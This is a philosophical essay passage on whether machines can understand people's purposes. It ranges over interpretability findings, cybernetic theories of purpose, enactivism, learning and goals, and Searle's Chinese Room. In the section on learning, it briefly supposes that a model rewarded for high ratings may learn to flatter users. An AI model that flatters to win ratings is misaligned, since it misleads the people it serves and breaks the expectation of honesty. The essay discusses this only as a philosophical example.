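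Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems, which are networks with many layers, often do understand their targets, but that this understanding is typically *fractured*. A network tends to learn a patchwork of regularities, each reliable in its own region, whereas a scientist would look for a few principles that apply everywhere. Its internal variables may not match the natural ones, and it may mix separate factors together or depend on cues that hold only in its training data. A trivial change to the input can then move it from one patch to another and sharply change its behaviour. Training favours patchworks because they are easy to find, and once one of them reduces the error, training does little to replace it. One study he cites found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, rather than by recalling stored answers or applying a general method. Freeborn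 remarks that plenty of students do the same, and he thinks much human understanding is piecemeal too.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Freeborn leaves language models for later work, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss language models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They draw on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three levels.

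*Conceptual understanding* connects the different forms in which one thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that peaks only for that bridge. When they raised the activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

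*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and, at its best, is updated as the facts change. The main example is a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever seeing a board or the rules. A single move in Othello can change the colour of many discs. Researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered the state of every square almost perfectly. They also carried out *interventions*, changing the internal activity to see whether behaviour changed as predicted. When they altered the network's record of a disc, it proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

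*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that generates them, as the circular method does for sums modulo 113.

The levels classify mechanisms, so one model can reach the highest level on one task and fall back on memorised fragments in another. Beckmann and Queloz therefore reject the view that language models approximate Blockhead, but they don't claim that the models work as we do. They think we should ask which mechanism handles a given task, which for the traveller means asking what produced the reply she received.

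### What a model of the traveller would contain

How much a model of a person must contain depends on its purpose, and an information desk needs far less than a therapist. Like the clerk, the machine can ignore why the traveller is going to Montreal, but it needs to represent her current goal, the steps that lead to it, and her beliefs, which it must keep separate from its own information. It also needs some way to work out how news would change these, so that after a cancellation it can predict that she will ask about hotels.

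The three levels apply here as well. At the conceptual level, the machine would be in the same internal state, one that stands for wanting to board, whether she asks when the train leaves or if she has missed it, in English or in French. At the next level, it would keep track of her as the conversation goes on. At the level of principles, it would connect wants and beliefs with actions in general, so it could cope with a man who asks about the Montreal train because he wants to avoid someone on it.

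If she sets off for platform 7 and the train then moves to platform 3, an adequate model contains both numbers, 3 for where the train is and 7 for where she believes it is, and predicts that she will wait in the wrong place. Psychologists test children for this ability with *false-belief tasks*. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews the results of giving such tasks to language models. In one task, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent and found that GPT-3.5, which had passed original versions of such tasks, often missed that the person could now see the popcorn.

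Pi and colleagues traced many errors of this sort, which look like the result of a memorised pattern, to a gap in how the models represented the physical world. The models had not inferred that people can see into a transparent bag, and stating this explicitly removed many of the mistakes. These models are several generations old, but the same problem could arise at the station. A machine might represent beliefs correctly and still misjudge the traveller because it hasn't inferred that she is standing in front of a departure board.

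A model of a person is also harder to check than a model of a game. Researchers could compare the Othello network's internal record with the real position, but nobody has a record of what the traveller wants beyond what she says and does.

### Models that guide nothing

Critics can object that an inner model is not enough for understanding unless it guides behaviour. A machine might contain a flawless model of the traveller and still print platform numbers from a template, much as someone can memorise Newton's law and keep misapplying it.

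The accounts above incorporate this point. Freeborn requires the system to *use* its model, and warns that a probe shows only that information is present. Beckmann and Queloz hold that an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and helps to explain its success. The same requirement applies to experiments that read information about users from a network. In the desk example, an experimenter could change the state that stands for wanting to board into one that stands for meeting someone. If the machine still gives a departure time, the state did not affect its answer.

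A critic may ask why the model matters if it counts only through what it makes the machine do. Sloman answers that knowing what guides the machine lets us predict what it will do in cases we haven't tried. Another answer comes from the Othello network, which seems to rely less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are good enough by then. Its moves before and after that change might look equally sensible. Similarly, a machine could work out what one traveller wants and answer the next by habit, and if both replies were right, only the inner workings would distinguish them.

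### Minds built differently

Another objection is that "the right inner workings" may just mean human ones. If so, the view begs the question, because it rules out machines of other designs before anyone has considered what they can do.

Block anticipated this by imagining Martians who behave just as we do, trade with us and write for our journals, but process information quite differently. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". He concludes only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. Freeborn deliberately avoids human-centred conditions. His examples of understanding without explicit symbols include a honeybee colony, which combines the directions given by several dancing bees although no single bee can do the calculation.

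That answers the charge of chauvinism, but makes it harder to say which designs fail. Block also describes a computer that starts from the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates what your fingers would type. He thinks it is arguably not intelligent, though he only sketches a reason. If the computer at the station simulated the human clerk in this way, it wouldn't need to grow with the length of the conversation, as the table does. The simulation would include the states of the clerk's brain that register what the traveller wants, and the printed reply would depend on them.

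By Freeborn's four conditions, this machine as a whole seems to understand her. Someone who sides with Block will say that it only calculates what a person who understood her would have said. The two sides disagree about whether working through a description of someone's thinking is itself a way of thinking. Examining the machine's inner workings further won't settle this, because both sides already agree about what they are.

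## The view that a machine must have purposes of its own

If the traveller misses the 6:15 because she was sent to the wrong platform, she may lose a night's sleep or a job interview. A clerk who sent her there may feel bad about it, but a machine loses nothing. Some philosophers conclude that the machine never understood her, however sensible its answers and however good its inner model of her. They hold that nothing matters to the machine, and that only something with purposes of its own can grasp the purposes of another. Most of the argument has been about whether machines can have purposes at all, and it goes back to three scientists who thought that some machines already had them.

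### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed a way to describe animals and machines in the same terms. The paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer. As Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts, they were trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. With Rosenblueth, a physiologist, they set aside what a thing is made of and looked only at how it and its surroundings affect each other. They then divided behaviour, which for them was any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, by a series of distinctions:

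- Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy, and *passive* if it doesn't, as when someone throws a stone.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal correct it along the way.
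- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if it aims at where the goal will be. A cat runs to where the mouse is going, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to.

The correction works by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the thing does next. A torpedo that seeks its target is "intrinsically purposeful". Being made for a purpose does not by itself make a machine purposeful. A clock has a use, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition, and a gun can be used for someone's purpose but can also be fired at random.

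A thermostat shows the mechanism at its simplest. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter from a book on behaviour called *The Things We Do*, divides such a device into a sensor, a comparator and an effector. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 20 degrees in a room at 18. The sensor reads 18. The comparator works out

error = target − reading = 20 − 18 = 2

and because the error is positive, the effector turns the heating on. The room warms up, the sensor registers the change, and when the error reaches zero the heating goes off. If someone opens a window, the reading falls and the process starts again. The thermostat makes up for the open window without detecting it, much as a car's cruise control holds its speed without distinguishing a hill from a headwind. All it controls is its own reading, so a candle under the sensor will leave the room cold.

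A homing device has to correct its course in the same way. Imagine a simplified torpedo that points 10 degrees to one side of a stationary ship and at each step turns back by a fraction k of its error. The next error is then

new error = (1 − k) × old error

With k = 0.5 the errors are 10, 5, 2.5, and the torpedo settles on its target. With k = 2.5 they are 10, −15, 22.5, so the torpedo swings wider each time and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that fails in this way, and compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

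By this definition, a machine at the station that detects the traveller heading for platform 1 and calls her back has a purpose, while the template has none. But the thermostat has one too, so if this were enough for having purposes of one's own, the condition would be very easy to meet.

### A clock that stops at midnight

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought the definition admitted far too much, since even a motionless object would "behave" if the things around it were moving. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reports two more of Taylor's cases. A roulette wheel that someone has added a weight to and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day both end up in a definite final condition, so by the definition both would have acquired a purpose. Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the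 goal of a lifeless process without implicitly relying on human purposes. When a torpedo hits a ship, it also explodes and its motor stops. Any of these could be the final condition, and we choose the hit because we know what torpedoes are for.

A further problem is that people can pursue things that do not exist. Nahas traces this problem to the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who observed in 1918 that a person can keep hunting for a pin that isn't there. The traveller is in the same position if she hurries to the station for a train that the railway cancelled an hour ago. She wants to board it, but there is no train with which she could reach a "definite correlation". Her goal must depend on what she believes, and a listener who considered only her relation to actual trains would miss it.

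Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in the earlier paper. They accepted some of his odd cases. According to Nahas, they revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as that of a compass needle or the weighted roulette wheel. They also insisted that we must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without speculating about the structure of whatever performs it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, quotes their main example, a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a driver.

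It makes almost no difference to the man on the road, because he has to dodge in either case. The example also suggests how to exclude the clock. If we push the car off course, it turns back towards the man, but if we move the stopped clock's hands to one o'clock, they stay there. The weighted wheel is harder to exclude, because it swings back when nudged. The 1943 paper could have set it aside as passive, because gravity moves it, but the reply gave up that restriction. The wheel has nothing that compares its position with a target, but we would have to look inside to find that out, which their method rules out.

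In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk later defended negative feedback as an account of purpose against Taylor's objections. He argued that evolution explains how feedback systems arise in nature, although evolution has no purpose and is not itself such a system. That might explain how a purpose can exist without anyone having intended it, but it doesn't yet explain how a purpose could matter to whatever has it.

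### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas accused Wiener and his colleagues of confusing serving a purpose with having one and carrying it out. A torpedo, in his view, only serves one. Nahas describes Jonas's example of a pilot steering a ship by instruments, where we readily say that the purpose is the pilot's rather than the ship's. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, the 1943 account has to assign the purpose to the whole assembly of sensors, rudder and hull. Jonas thought this was wrong about the device, and that feedback didn't adequately describe the pilot either. The pilot keeps the ship on course as a means to some further end, which the feedback description leaves out.

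Someone who is only following orders is acting as a robot, Jonas says, using a word that comes from the Czech for forced labour. The purpose then lies with his commander. But the commander's purpose also needs explaining, and so on, until we reach ends that someone pursues for their own sake. Jonas located the source of such ends in life itself, writing that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal." Unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, an organism exists only as long as it keeps taking in material and energy, so it always has something to do and something to lose.

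The human clerk and the machine both serve the railway's purposes, but the clerk took the job for his own reasons and can leave it. The machine has the goal of helping travellers catch their trains because the people who installed it gave it that goal. This difference is real, but it cannot lie only in where the goals came from, since parents and teachers give children many goals that are still the children's own.

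*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* suggests another difference. A driver can press a button to change the cruise control's target speed, but nobody can do this to the driver. A passenger can ask her to slow down, and she may speed up to annoy him. Having a target that others can't set directly isn't sufficient either, or we could give a thermostat a purpose of its own by gluing its dial in place. The glued thermostat has no further goal from which its target could come. The chapter credits the engineer William Powers with a theory that supplies such goals, in which an organism contains a hierarchy of control systems. The driver's goal of arriving on time, for example, might set her target speed, which in turn sets how hard she presses the pedal.

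Margaret Boden's *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (1972) defended the use of purposive explanations for machines. She was responding partly to the psychologist William McDougall, who had argued that mechanism and purpose are incompatible. Boden argued that an explanation by goals loses something when it is translated into one by mechanisms, but that a mechanism can still underlie every purpose. A purposive explanation refers to how a system represents a goal and uses that representation to guide what it does, and computer programs can have states that do this. This deals with the missing pin, because a system can represent a pin that isn't there. It also gives us good reason to say that a machine is looking for a connection to Montreal, and to correct it when it looks for the wrong one. Jonas could accept all this and still ask what the connection means to the machine.

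### Why Haugeland thought computers don't give a damn

So far the dispute has been about purposes. The philosopher John Haugeland connected it to understanding other people's purposes in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979). He asked what it takes to understand an ordinary story, and described several kinds of *holism*, or ways that understanding a part depends on understanding something larger.

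We can't assign a meaning to a single remark in isolation, because an interpretation has to make sense of a whole pattern of what someone says and does. Understanding a remark also takes common sense. If someone left a raincoat in the bathtub because "it" was still wet, we know that the coat was wet and not the tub, but only because we know about coats and tubs. The situation matters too. In one of Haugeland's stories, some boys put away their guns and run out to the car. The guns are toys if the boys' father has just come home, but real if the police have just interrupted a robbery.

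These kinds of holism make understanding difficult for a machine, but they require knowledge and the ability to use it. Today's language models routinely handle sentences like these. Haugeland's final kind, *existential holism*, concerns instead what is at stake for the people involved. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* explain it through guilt, shame and embarrassment. Such experiences enlarge or diminish a person's sense of who they are, and some of what people say makes sense only to someone who shares that vulnerability. Computers have no self to diminish, which Haugeland summarized by saying that they "don't give a damn".

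One of his examples is translating an embarrassing episode into German, which a translator can't do properly without seeing what was embarrassing about it. Similarly, suppose the traveller at the station can't afford another ticket and lowers her voice to ask whether her cheap one is valid on the 6:15. A clerk who repeats the question loudly has understood her words but not that she is embarrassed.

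The example shows that a listener has to recognise embarrassment and let it shape the reply, but it is less clear that the listener has to be capable of feeling it. A translator who never felt embarrassed but knew exactly what embarrasses other people, and how they talk about it afterwards, might choose all the right words. Haugeland needs a reason to think that nobody could know this without being capable of embarrassment.

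*Haugeland's understanding* (2025), an article in *Continental Philosophy Review*, reads Haugeland alongside Martin Heidegger and argues that care, and the capacity to take responsibility, make understanding possible. It contrasts *additive* and *transformative* approaches. On an additive approach, people process information as a machine might, and caring is a further layer. On a transformative approach, caring changes everything a person does with information, so removing it wouldn't leave a layer of uncaring understanding behind. The article presents existential holism as a criticism of additive theories in general. If that criticism is right, the example of a perfectly informed translator who can't be embarrassed wrongly assumes that understanding can be separated from caring.

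If the clerk gives a traveller the wrong platform, he is responsible for the mistake. When he realises what he has done, he may run after the traveller, and he will probably check the board before he answers the next person. A machine can print an apology and check the board again, but defenders of this view will say that it isn't responsible for its mistake.

### A stake in staying alive

Evan Thompson, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Tom Froese have developed Jonas's idea about life into what they call the *enactive* account. On their view, an organism continually produces and repairs itself, and can fail to. Some events are therefore good or bad for the organism, whatever any observer thinks. By acting on that difference, the organism gives its surroundings a significance they wouldn't otherwise have. Thompson's standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food because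 the bacterium needs it to go on existing, not because of its chemistry alone.

Di Paolo saw that self-production isn't quite enough, because it distinguishes being alive from being dead but not doing well from doing badly. He added *adaptivity*, an organism's ability to detect that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and to act before it reaches them. A candle flame lacks adaptivity. It keeps itself going by drawing in air and melting more wax, but it does nothing to protect itself from a draught.

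On the enactive account, then, a thermostat has no purposes of its own, because if it fails, the room gets cold but the thermostat is unharmed. Nahas makes a similar point about Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, who compared the conditions an organism has to maintain with the dials on a ship that must stay within a certain range. The ship's continued existence doesn't depend on those readings. Nahas also describes the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's idea that a living thing can adopt new norms when its circumstances change, whereas a simple feedback device keeps to the norm someone gave it.

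On this view, giving a machine more goals, or better ones, won't give it a stake in anything. Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in 2009 that designers would instead have to create the conditions for a system to maintain and regulate itself. A robot that looks for its charger when its battery is low is an awkward case for this view. An enactivist can reply that someone could recharge a robot a month after its battery went flat with nothing lost, whereas an animal that starves is dead. But frozen embryos can also stop and start again, and they are generally considered alive.

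The account also has trouble with ordinary human goals. Getting to Montreal tonight does nothing to keep the traveller alive, and people pursue many things that shorten their lives. Barandiaran and Rama (2025) locate goals in sensorimotor organisation, the way an agent's sensing and acting fit together, and not only in the chemistry that keeps it alive. The habit of taking an evening walk is a rough example. Each walk makes the next more likely, and the habit fades if the person stops, so it has its own conditions for continuing. This seems to make the requirement less strict for machines. A robot without a metabolism might still have patterns of sensing and acting that persist only through use, although a printed answer about a platform does not come from such patterns.

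### Whether learning can give a machine goals

Long before machines could learn, Perry suggested that purpose begins with learning. He thought a thermostat's adjustments didn't yet involve means and ends. When an animal follows the maxim "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again", one lasting tendency keeps it trying and determines what counts as success. Its particular actions are means because it has selected them for leading to that success.

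Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) makes a related argument about two kinds of training. In *supervised learning*, a system receives inputs together with the right outputs and adjusts itself to match them. In *reinforcement learning*, it acts, receives a reward that depends on the results, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over a series of actions. Butlin argues that both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, but that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output causes, including its effect on later inputs. He concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained only by supervised learning are not.

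Suppose one machine clerk learns from transcripts of good clerks, and its replies improve only by coming closer to those in the transcripts. A second receives a reward whenever a traveller gets where she was going. The second machine may learn to ask "Are you travelling or meeting someone?" before answering. The question brings no reward itself, but the traveller's answer makes the machine's next reply more useful. The machine has adopted a means because it serves an end. Developers usually train language models by both methods, so their training alone doesn't show which clerk they resemble.

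Jonas's supporters will say that the second machine still only serves a purpose, since somebody chose the reward. But designers don't always get the goal they had in mind. If they reward the machine for high ratings, hoping to make it helpful, it may learn to flatter. Nobody wanted it to flatter, so it would be odd to call flattery the designers' purpose, even indirectly. Learning can apparently give a machine goals of its own, at least in the sense that they explain what it does and nobody else holds them.

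Those goals may still not matter to the machine. The reward changed its internal settings during training, but once training is over, a missed train may change nothing in it. An enactivist can therefore accept Butlin's distinction and still deny that either clerk has a stake in what happens to the traveller.

### Whether a stake helps one understand another's

Even if no machine has purposes of its own, it doesn't follow that a machine can't understand ours. The dispute is over whether having purposes is necessary for understanding others, since it clearly isn't sufficient. On the enactive account, a bacterium has purposes, but it understands nobody. A cat wants to catch a mouse, and it may predict where the mouse will run without any idea of what the mouse wants.

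One reason for this view is that we may need purposes of our own to recognise them in others. Jonas held that we infer purposes in other living things from our own experience of having them, and he saw no other basis for the idea. People may well learn what wanting is this way. The clerk, who hates opera, can understand a traveller rushing to one because he has rushed to other things. That experience may have taught him that people want some things for the sake of others, give up a coffee to catch a train, and get upset when a plan falls through. But a machine could learn those relations from what people say and write about their plans. If something is still missing, it would seem to be what wanting feels like, so the machine would need experience rather than purposes of its own.

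Another reason for the view is that a creature with needs can use them to sort the endless facts about a railway station by relevance. But those needs pick out what is relevant to the creature itself. A clerk at the end of his shift wants to go home, which gives him a reason to keep his answer short. To see that the platform number matters, he has to sort the facts by the traveller's goal, as Perrault, Allen and Cohen's cooperative listener does. A machine can organise its behaviour around her goal too, and an interest of its own, such as an interest in good ratings, might even get in the way.

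Having a stake in the outcome affects how hard people try. Someone who cares whether the traveller gets home is more likely to notice her hesitation, ask another question and watch which way she walks. Over time, such a person will probably understand more people better. This makes caring a cause of understanding, but it doesn't show that caring is part of understanding. A doctor who is afraid of being sued may examine patients more thoroughly, but the fear is not part of the diagnosis. If caring contributes careful checking, training might produce the same checking without the caring.

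Defenders of the transformative view will object, fairly, that this reasoning assumes understanding can be separated from care, which is the point in dispute. But they then have to say what an uncaring listener would get wrong. We can look for mistakes that only such a listener makes, perhaps with people who are ashamed or afraid. If there are none, the claim is about what constitutes understanding, and no record of the machine's dealings with travellers could count for or against it.

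The inference that a machine cannot understand because it has no stake of its own therefore looks weak when a traveller wants to catch her train. The machine has to get right what matters to her, and none of these arguments shows that anything must matter to the machine for it to do so. The inference is stronger when people want their listener to be affected by what they say. If the traveller tells a friend about the night she spent stranded in the station, and later says that the friend understood, she may mean partly that the friend cared about what had happened to her.

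## The view that understanding a person takes human concerns or experience

A creature can have purposes of its own and still be a poor judge of people. Grimm imagined a visitor from a distant part of the universe studying a human being. The visitor presumably wants things, so Haugeland's complaint that computers care about nothing would not apply to it. But it may not share our concerns, and it may never have been lonely or tried to impress a stranger. Some philosophers conclude that a listener needs concerns like ours to understand us. Others think it has to be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that listener.

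An argument for one of these claims may not support the other. The visitor might be conscious and care about nothing that we care about, and a machine might pursue goals and give them up in much the same order as we do without experiencing anything. People easily confuse the two claims because human beings have both the concerns and the experience.

### Thinking another person's thoughts again

The claim about shared concerns grew out of a dispute over how to study history. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) thought the natural sciences should explain events by causal laws, while the human sciences should seek to understand human and historical life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) adds that he didn't draw the line sharply and allowed causal explanations in psychology and economics. Dilthey thought historians have to grasp lived experience,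 which includes people's emotions and decisions as well as their beliefs. In his view, we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see how it helps to realise that person's basic values.

Dilthey's standard is much higher than the one the station clerk meets. The clerk knows that the traveller wants to board the 6:15. Suppose she is going to Montreal to make peace with her brother after ten years of silence. By this standard, the clerk doesn't understand the journey until he knows this and sees what her family means to her.

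R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943), an English philosopher and historian, described how a historian might reach that understanding. We can study a person's thoughts from outside, noting how they depend on one another, or we can *re-enact* them by thinking them through again ourselves. To re-enact the traveller's question, the clerk would start from what she knows, want what she wants, and find himself about to ask which platform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a skilled psychologist who might chart exactly how Abraham Lincoln's hopes, fears and beliefs were related, and still not grasp how the world looked to him.

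Re-enactment seems to need shared concerns because a consideration has to matter to us before we can reason from it. Someone who has never minded what a brother thought of them can record that another person wants a brother's forgiveness, but may not be able to think the thought through. Positivist critics of the tradition, who wanted the social sciences to use the methods of the natural sciences, pointed out that shared concerns also cause mistakes, because we easily project our own onto other people. They added that even living through events doesn't guarantee that we can explain them, so reliving someone else's in imagination can't guarantee it either. Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that we can never leave our own concerns behind, and that at best we can partly merge our outlook with the other person's.

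The most radical version of the tradition held that we can understand only what has an inner life. On this view, we can learn facts about stones and beetles without understanding them. Grimm (2016) rejects this in *Why Study History?*. A historian might explain Alexander's invasion of India by his desire to reach the ends of the world and his belief that the invasion would take him there. Grimm thinks this historian is doing what a scientist does, finding out what depends on what. If this were all there is to understanding people, a machine could do it without sharing any human concerns.

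### Seeing some good in what another person wants

Grimm thinks understanding a person takes more than grasping how things depend on one another. In another paper from 2016, which Morales-Carbonell (2021) examines closely in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*, he describes a man who is devoted to collecting saucers of mud. We might learn how the man's beliefs and desires fit together, simulate his thinking and predict where he will go for his next saucer, but the project would still baffle us because we can't see why anyone would want it. According to Grimm, we lack the ability to see the man's goal as worth wanting, and this takes a different attitude of mind from working out dependencies.

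A person can see some good in an aim without approving of it. Grimm's example is a television programme in which the classicist Mary Beard walks through the ruins of Ephesus, a centre of the Roman slave trade. She guesses that the people who came there to buy slaves thought they were doing their shopping, looking for a gardener or a hairdresser and worrying about being cheated. Beard's purpose is to understand them "rather than just deplore" what happened. Grimm suggests that a slave owner may even have regretted the slaves' suffering, but seen it as the bad luck of losing a war, which might one day happen to him.

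Grimm resists condemnation partly for the sake of accuracy. If we assume that the buyers were sadists, we will probably get their motives wrong. He recommends asking under what "aspect of the good" they acted, meaning what seemed good to them about what they did. He also warns against the opposite fault of never blaming anyone, which leads to false beliefs too. For him, avoiding both faults is part of the skill of understanding people, as a steady hand is part of an archer's skill and not just preparation for it. O'Brien, in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, also thinks that evaluation is part of understanding. She argues that readers gain one kind of understanding of people's actions only by assessing how good those people's reasons were.

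The Roman example suggests that the concerns we need to share can be very general. Viewers of Beard's programme can see how a slave buyer might have thought about his morning if they know what it is to want a bargain and to fear being cheated, even if they don't want a slave themselves. We can't understand the mud collector because we can't find even a general concern behind what he does.

Missing the point of an aim also has practical consequences. Someone who can't see what is good about saucers of mud won't know whether a bucket of mud would please the collector, or whether he would accept a photograph if a saucer broke. People who see the point of an aim can usually tell which substitutes would be acceptable, so we can check part of Grimm's idea. But knowing which substitutes the collector would accept looks like knowing how his satisfaction depends on what he gets, and Grimm wanted to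 go beyond that kind of understanding.

Morales-Carbonell raises a similar doubt. He argues that "desirable" must mean that I could desire the thing, not just that somebody could, because somebody could desire almost anything. To judge that, I have to know something about my own capacity for desire, which I can learn about in the same ways I learn about other people's. To decide whether Sven could want chocolate, for example, I can consider what he has eaten before, what his similar sister likes, or how he would act in an imagined situation. In each case I rely on facts about his circumstances, such as whether there is chocolate where he lives and whether it has ever given him a stomach ache. So in many cases, seeing how something could be good to someone means grasping how things depend on one another.

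Morales-Carbonell allows one exception. When we imagine ourselves in another person's position, we sometimes actually want what they want. We didn't reason our way to the desire, and we don't act on it, because the beliefs that go with it are only imagined. He thinks such moments are valuable, but he doesn't claim that understanding others depends on them.

If he is right, a machine could acquire much of what Grimm describes by learning which circumstances make which things attractive to people. It would miss only the moments of shared wanting, unless it could want things too. Grimm can reply that the machine would then know that people find bargains attractive without seeing anything attractive in them, much as we might know everything about the mud collector's habits without seeing the appeal of mud. This reply is good if the machine knows only what people like, but less convincing if it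 can also tell what would please them instead, what they would give up for the things they like and when they would stop wanting them.

### Mixed motives and interruptions

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1963 that machines would not think as people do. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) quotes three features of human thought that Neisser found missing from computer programs. Human thinking is part of a process of growth that builds on itself. It begins in close association with feelings, and that association is never entirely lost. Almost everything people do also serves several motives at once. A traveller who asks about her train, for example, may also want to look competent and avoid holding up the queue.

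Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, agreed that the programs of the time differed from people in these ways. Most of them pursued a single top-level goal. Such a program, walking to the 1400 block of a street, would repeat "walk a block, cross an intersection" until it arrived, and each step would serve that goal. Simon set out to show that a system that attends to only a few things at a time could still have many motives.

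One method is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the system has finished with the present one. The system therefore needs ways of finishing. It can stop when it has reached its goal, done well enough, run out of time, or failed at everything it knows how to try. Another method is to build several requirements into the goal itself. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by putting on a dinner jacket and eating legally acquired roast beef with a knife and fork. We could equally call his goal dining in the jacket or satisfying his hunger. A machine at the station could likewise look for a reply that is correct, short and not embarrassing to the person who asked.

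Some things can't wait in a queue, so Simon added an interrupt system. Part of the system monitors for urgent conditions and can stop whatever the rest is doing. Sudden loud events can trigger it, and so can bodily needs or an association in memory that arouses anxiety. A need such as thirst grows with time and interrupts when it reaches a threshold. Simon proposed that this mechanism has the properties we usually ascribe to emotion. On this account, fear is part of what makes someone stop reading a timetable when the fire alarm rings.

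Simon's queue of goals and interrupts are a good answer to the charge that a designed system has to be single-minded. They don't show that such a system would feel anything, and Simon explicitly set aside the subjective feelings that people report. He also left growth and development to another paper. A machine with many motives might not have human ones, since the queue and interrupts determine only how goals compete. They could equally control a creature that would interrupt any other activity to get a saucer of mud.

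John McCarthy saw no need to give machines human motives. In a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he suggested that the problems people face largely determine how human intellect is organised, so a Martian or a machine with similar problems would need a similar organisation. But human motivation seemed to him to have many accidental features that Martians might not share and that we wouldn't be inclined to build into machines. He thought that intelligent behaviour doesn't require love or hate, though programmers could probably make computers exhibit them. He expected humour and the appreciation of beauty to be much harder to model. He presented the contrast between intellect and motivation as an opinion, without arguing for it in the note.

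If McCarthy is right, a machine can be intelligent without human motives, but some human feelings will be harder for it to understand than they are for a person. The machine could work out why a traveller wants the platform number, since anyone catching a train needs to know where it leaves from. But if jealousy and homesickness are accidents of our history, it could not work them out in this way. It would have to learn about them from us, whereas a person can start by asking what they would feel themselves.

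But the difficulty is about where the knowledge comes from, and a machine could draw on the enormous amount that people have written about their jealousies. McCarthy's trip-planning program would need to ascribe wants to people without sharing them. That seems possible for motives the machine has learned about, but it may miss those that nobody thinks to write down. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel called such unnoticed assumptions "for granteds". Grimm thinks that we have to uncover our own before we can set them aside and take up someone else's. A machine with different motives might notice some that we miss, because it wouldn't take them for granted.

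### The Chinese Room

Even a machine with a perfect record of human concerns might not understand what the record is about. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument for this worry. The argument concerns programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale developed to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could give such answers because they contained information about what normally happens in restaurants. Some people claimed that the programs literally understood the stories, and Searle replied with a thought experiment.

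1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch, with rules in English for matching the two.
2. They give him a third batch, with more rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back. He can follow all these rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols.
3. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he sends back answers, and the English rules a program.
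4. He becomes so quick, and the rules so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
5. He also answers questions about stories in English, just as well. He understands these stories, but he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones.
6. For the Chinese stories he has everything that a computer running the program would have. So running the program is not enough for understanding, whether a man or a computer runs it.

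Searle's argument goes further than Block's, which a designer could answer by replacing the giant table with richer processing. Searle says the details of the program don't matter, because a person could follow any program's rules by matching the shapes of the symbols without knowing what they mean. He says this rule-following lacks *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about a hamburger.

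Many people answer with the *systems reply*, which holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rule book and notes does. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, Searle argues, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone says that a subsystem inside him understands, Searle answers that this subsystem has only rules for which squiggle follows which, whereas the man, as an English speaker, knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand.

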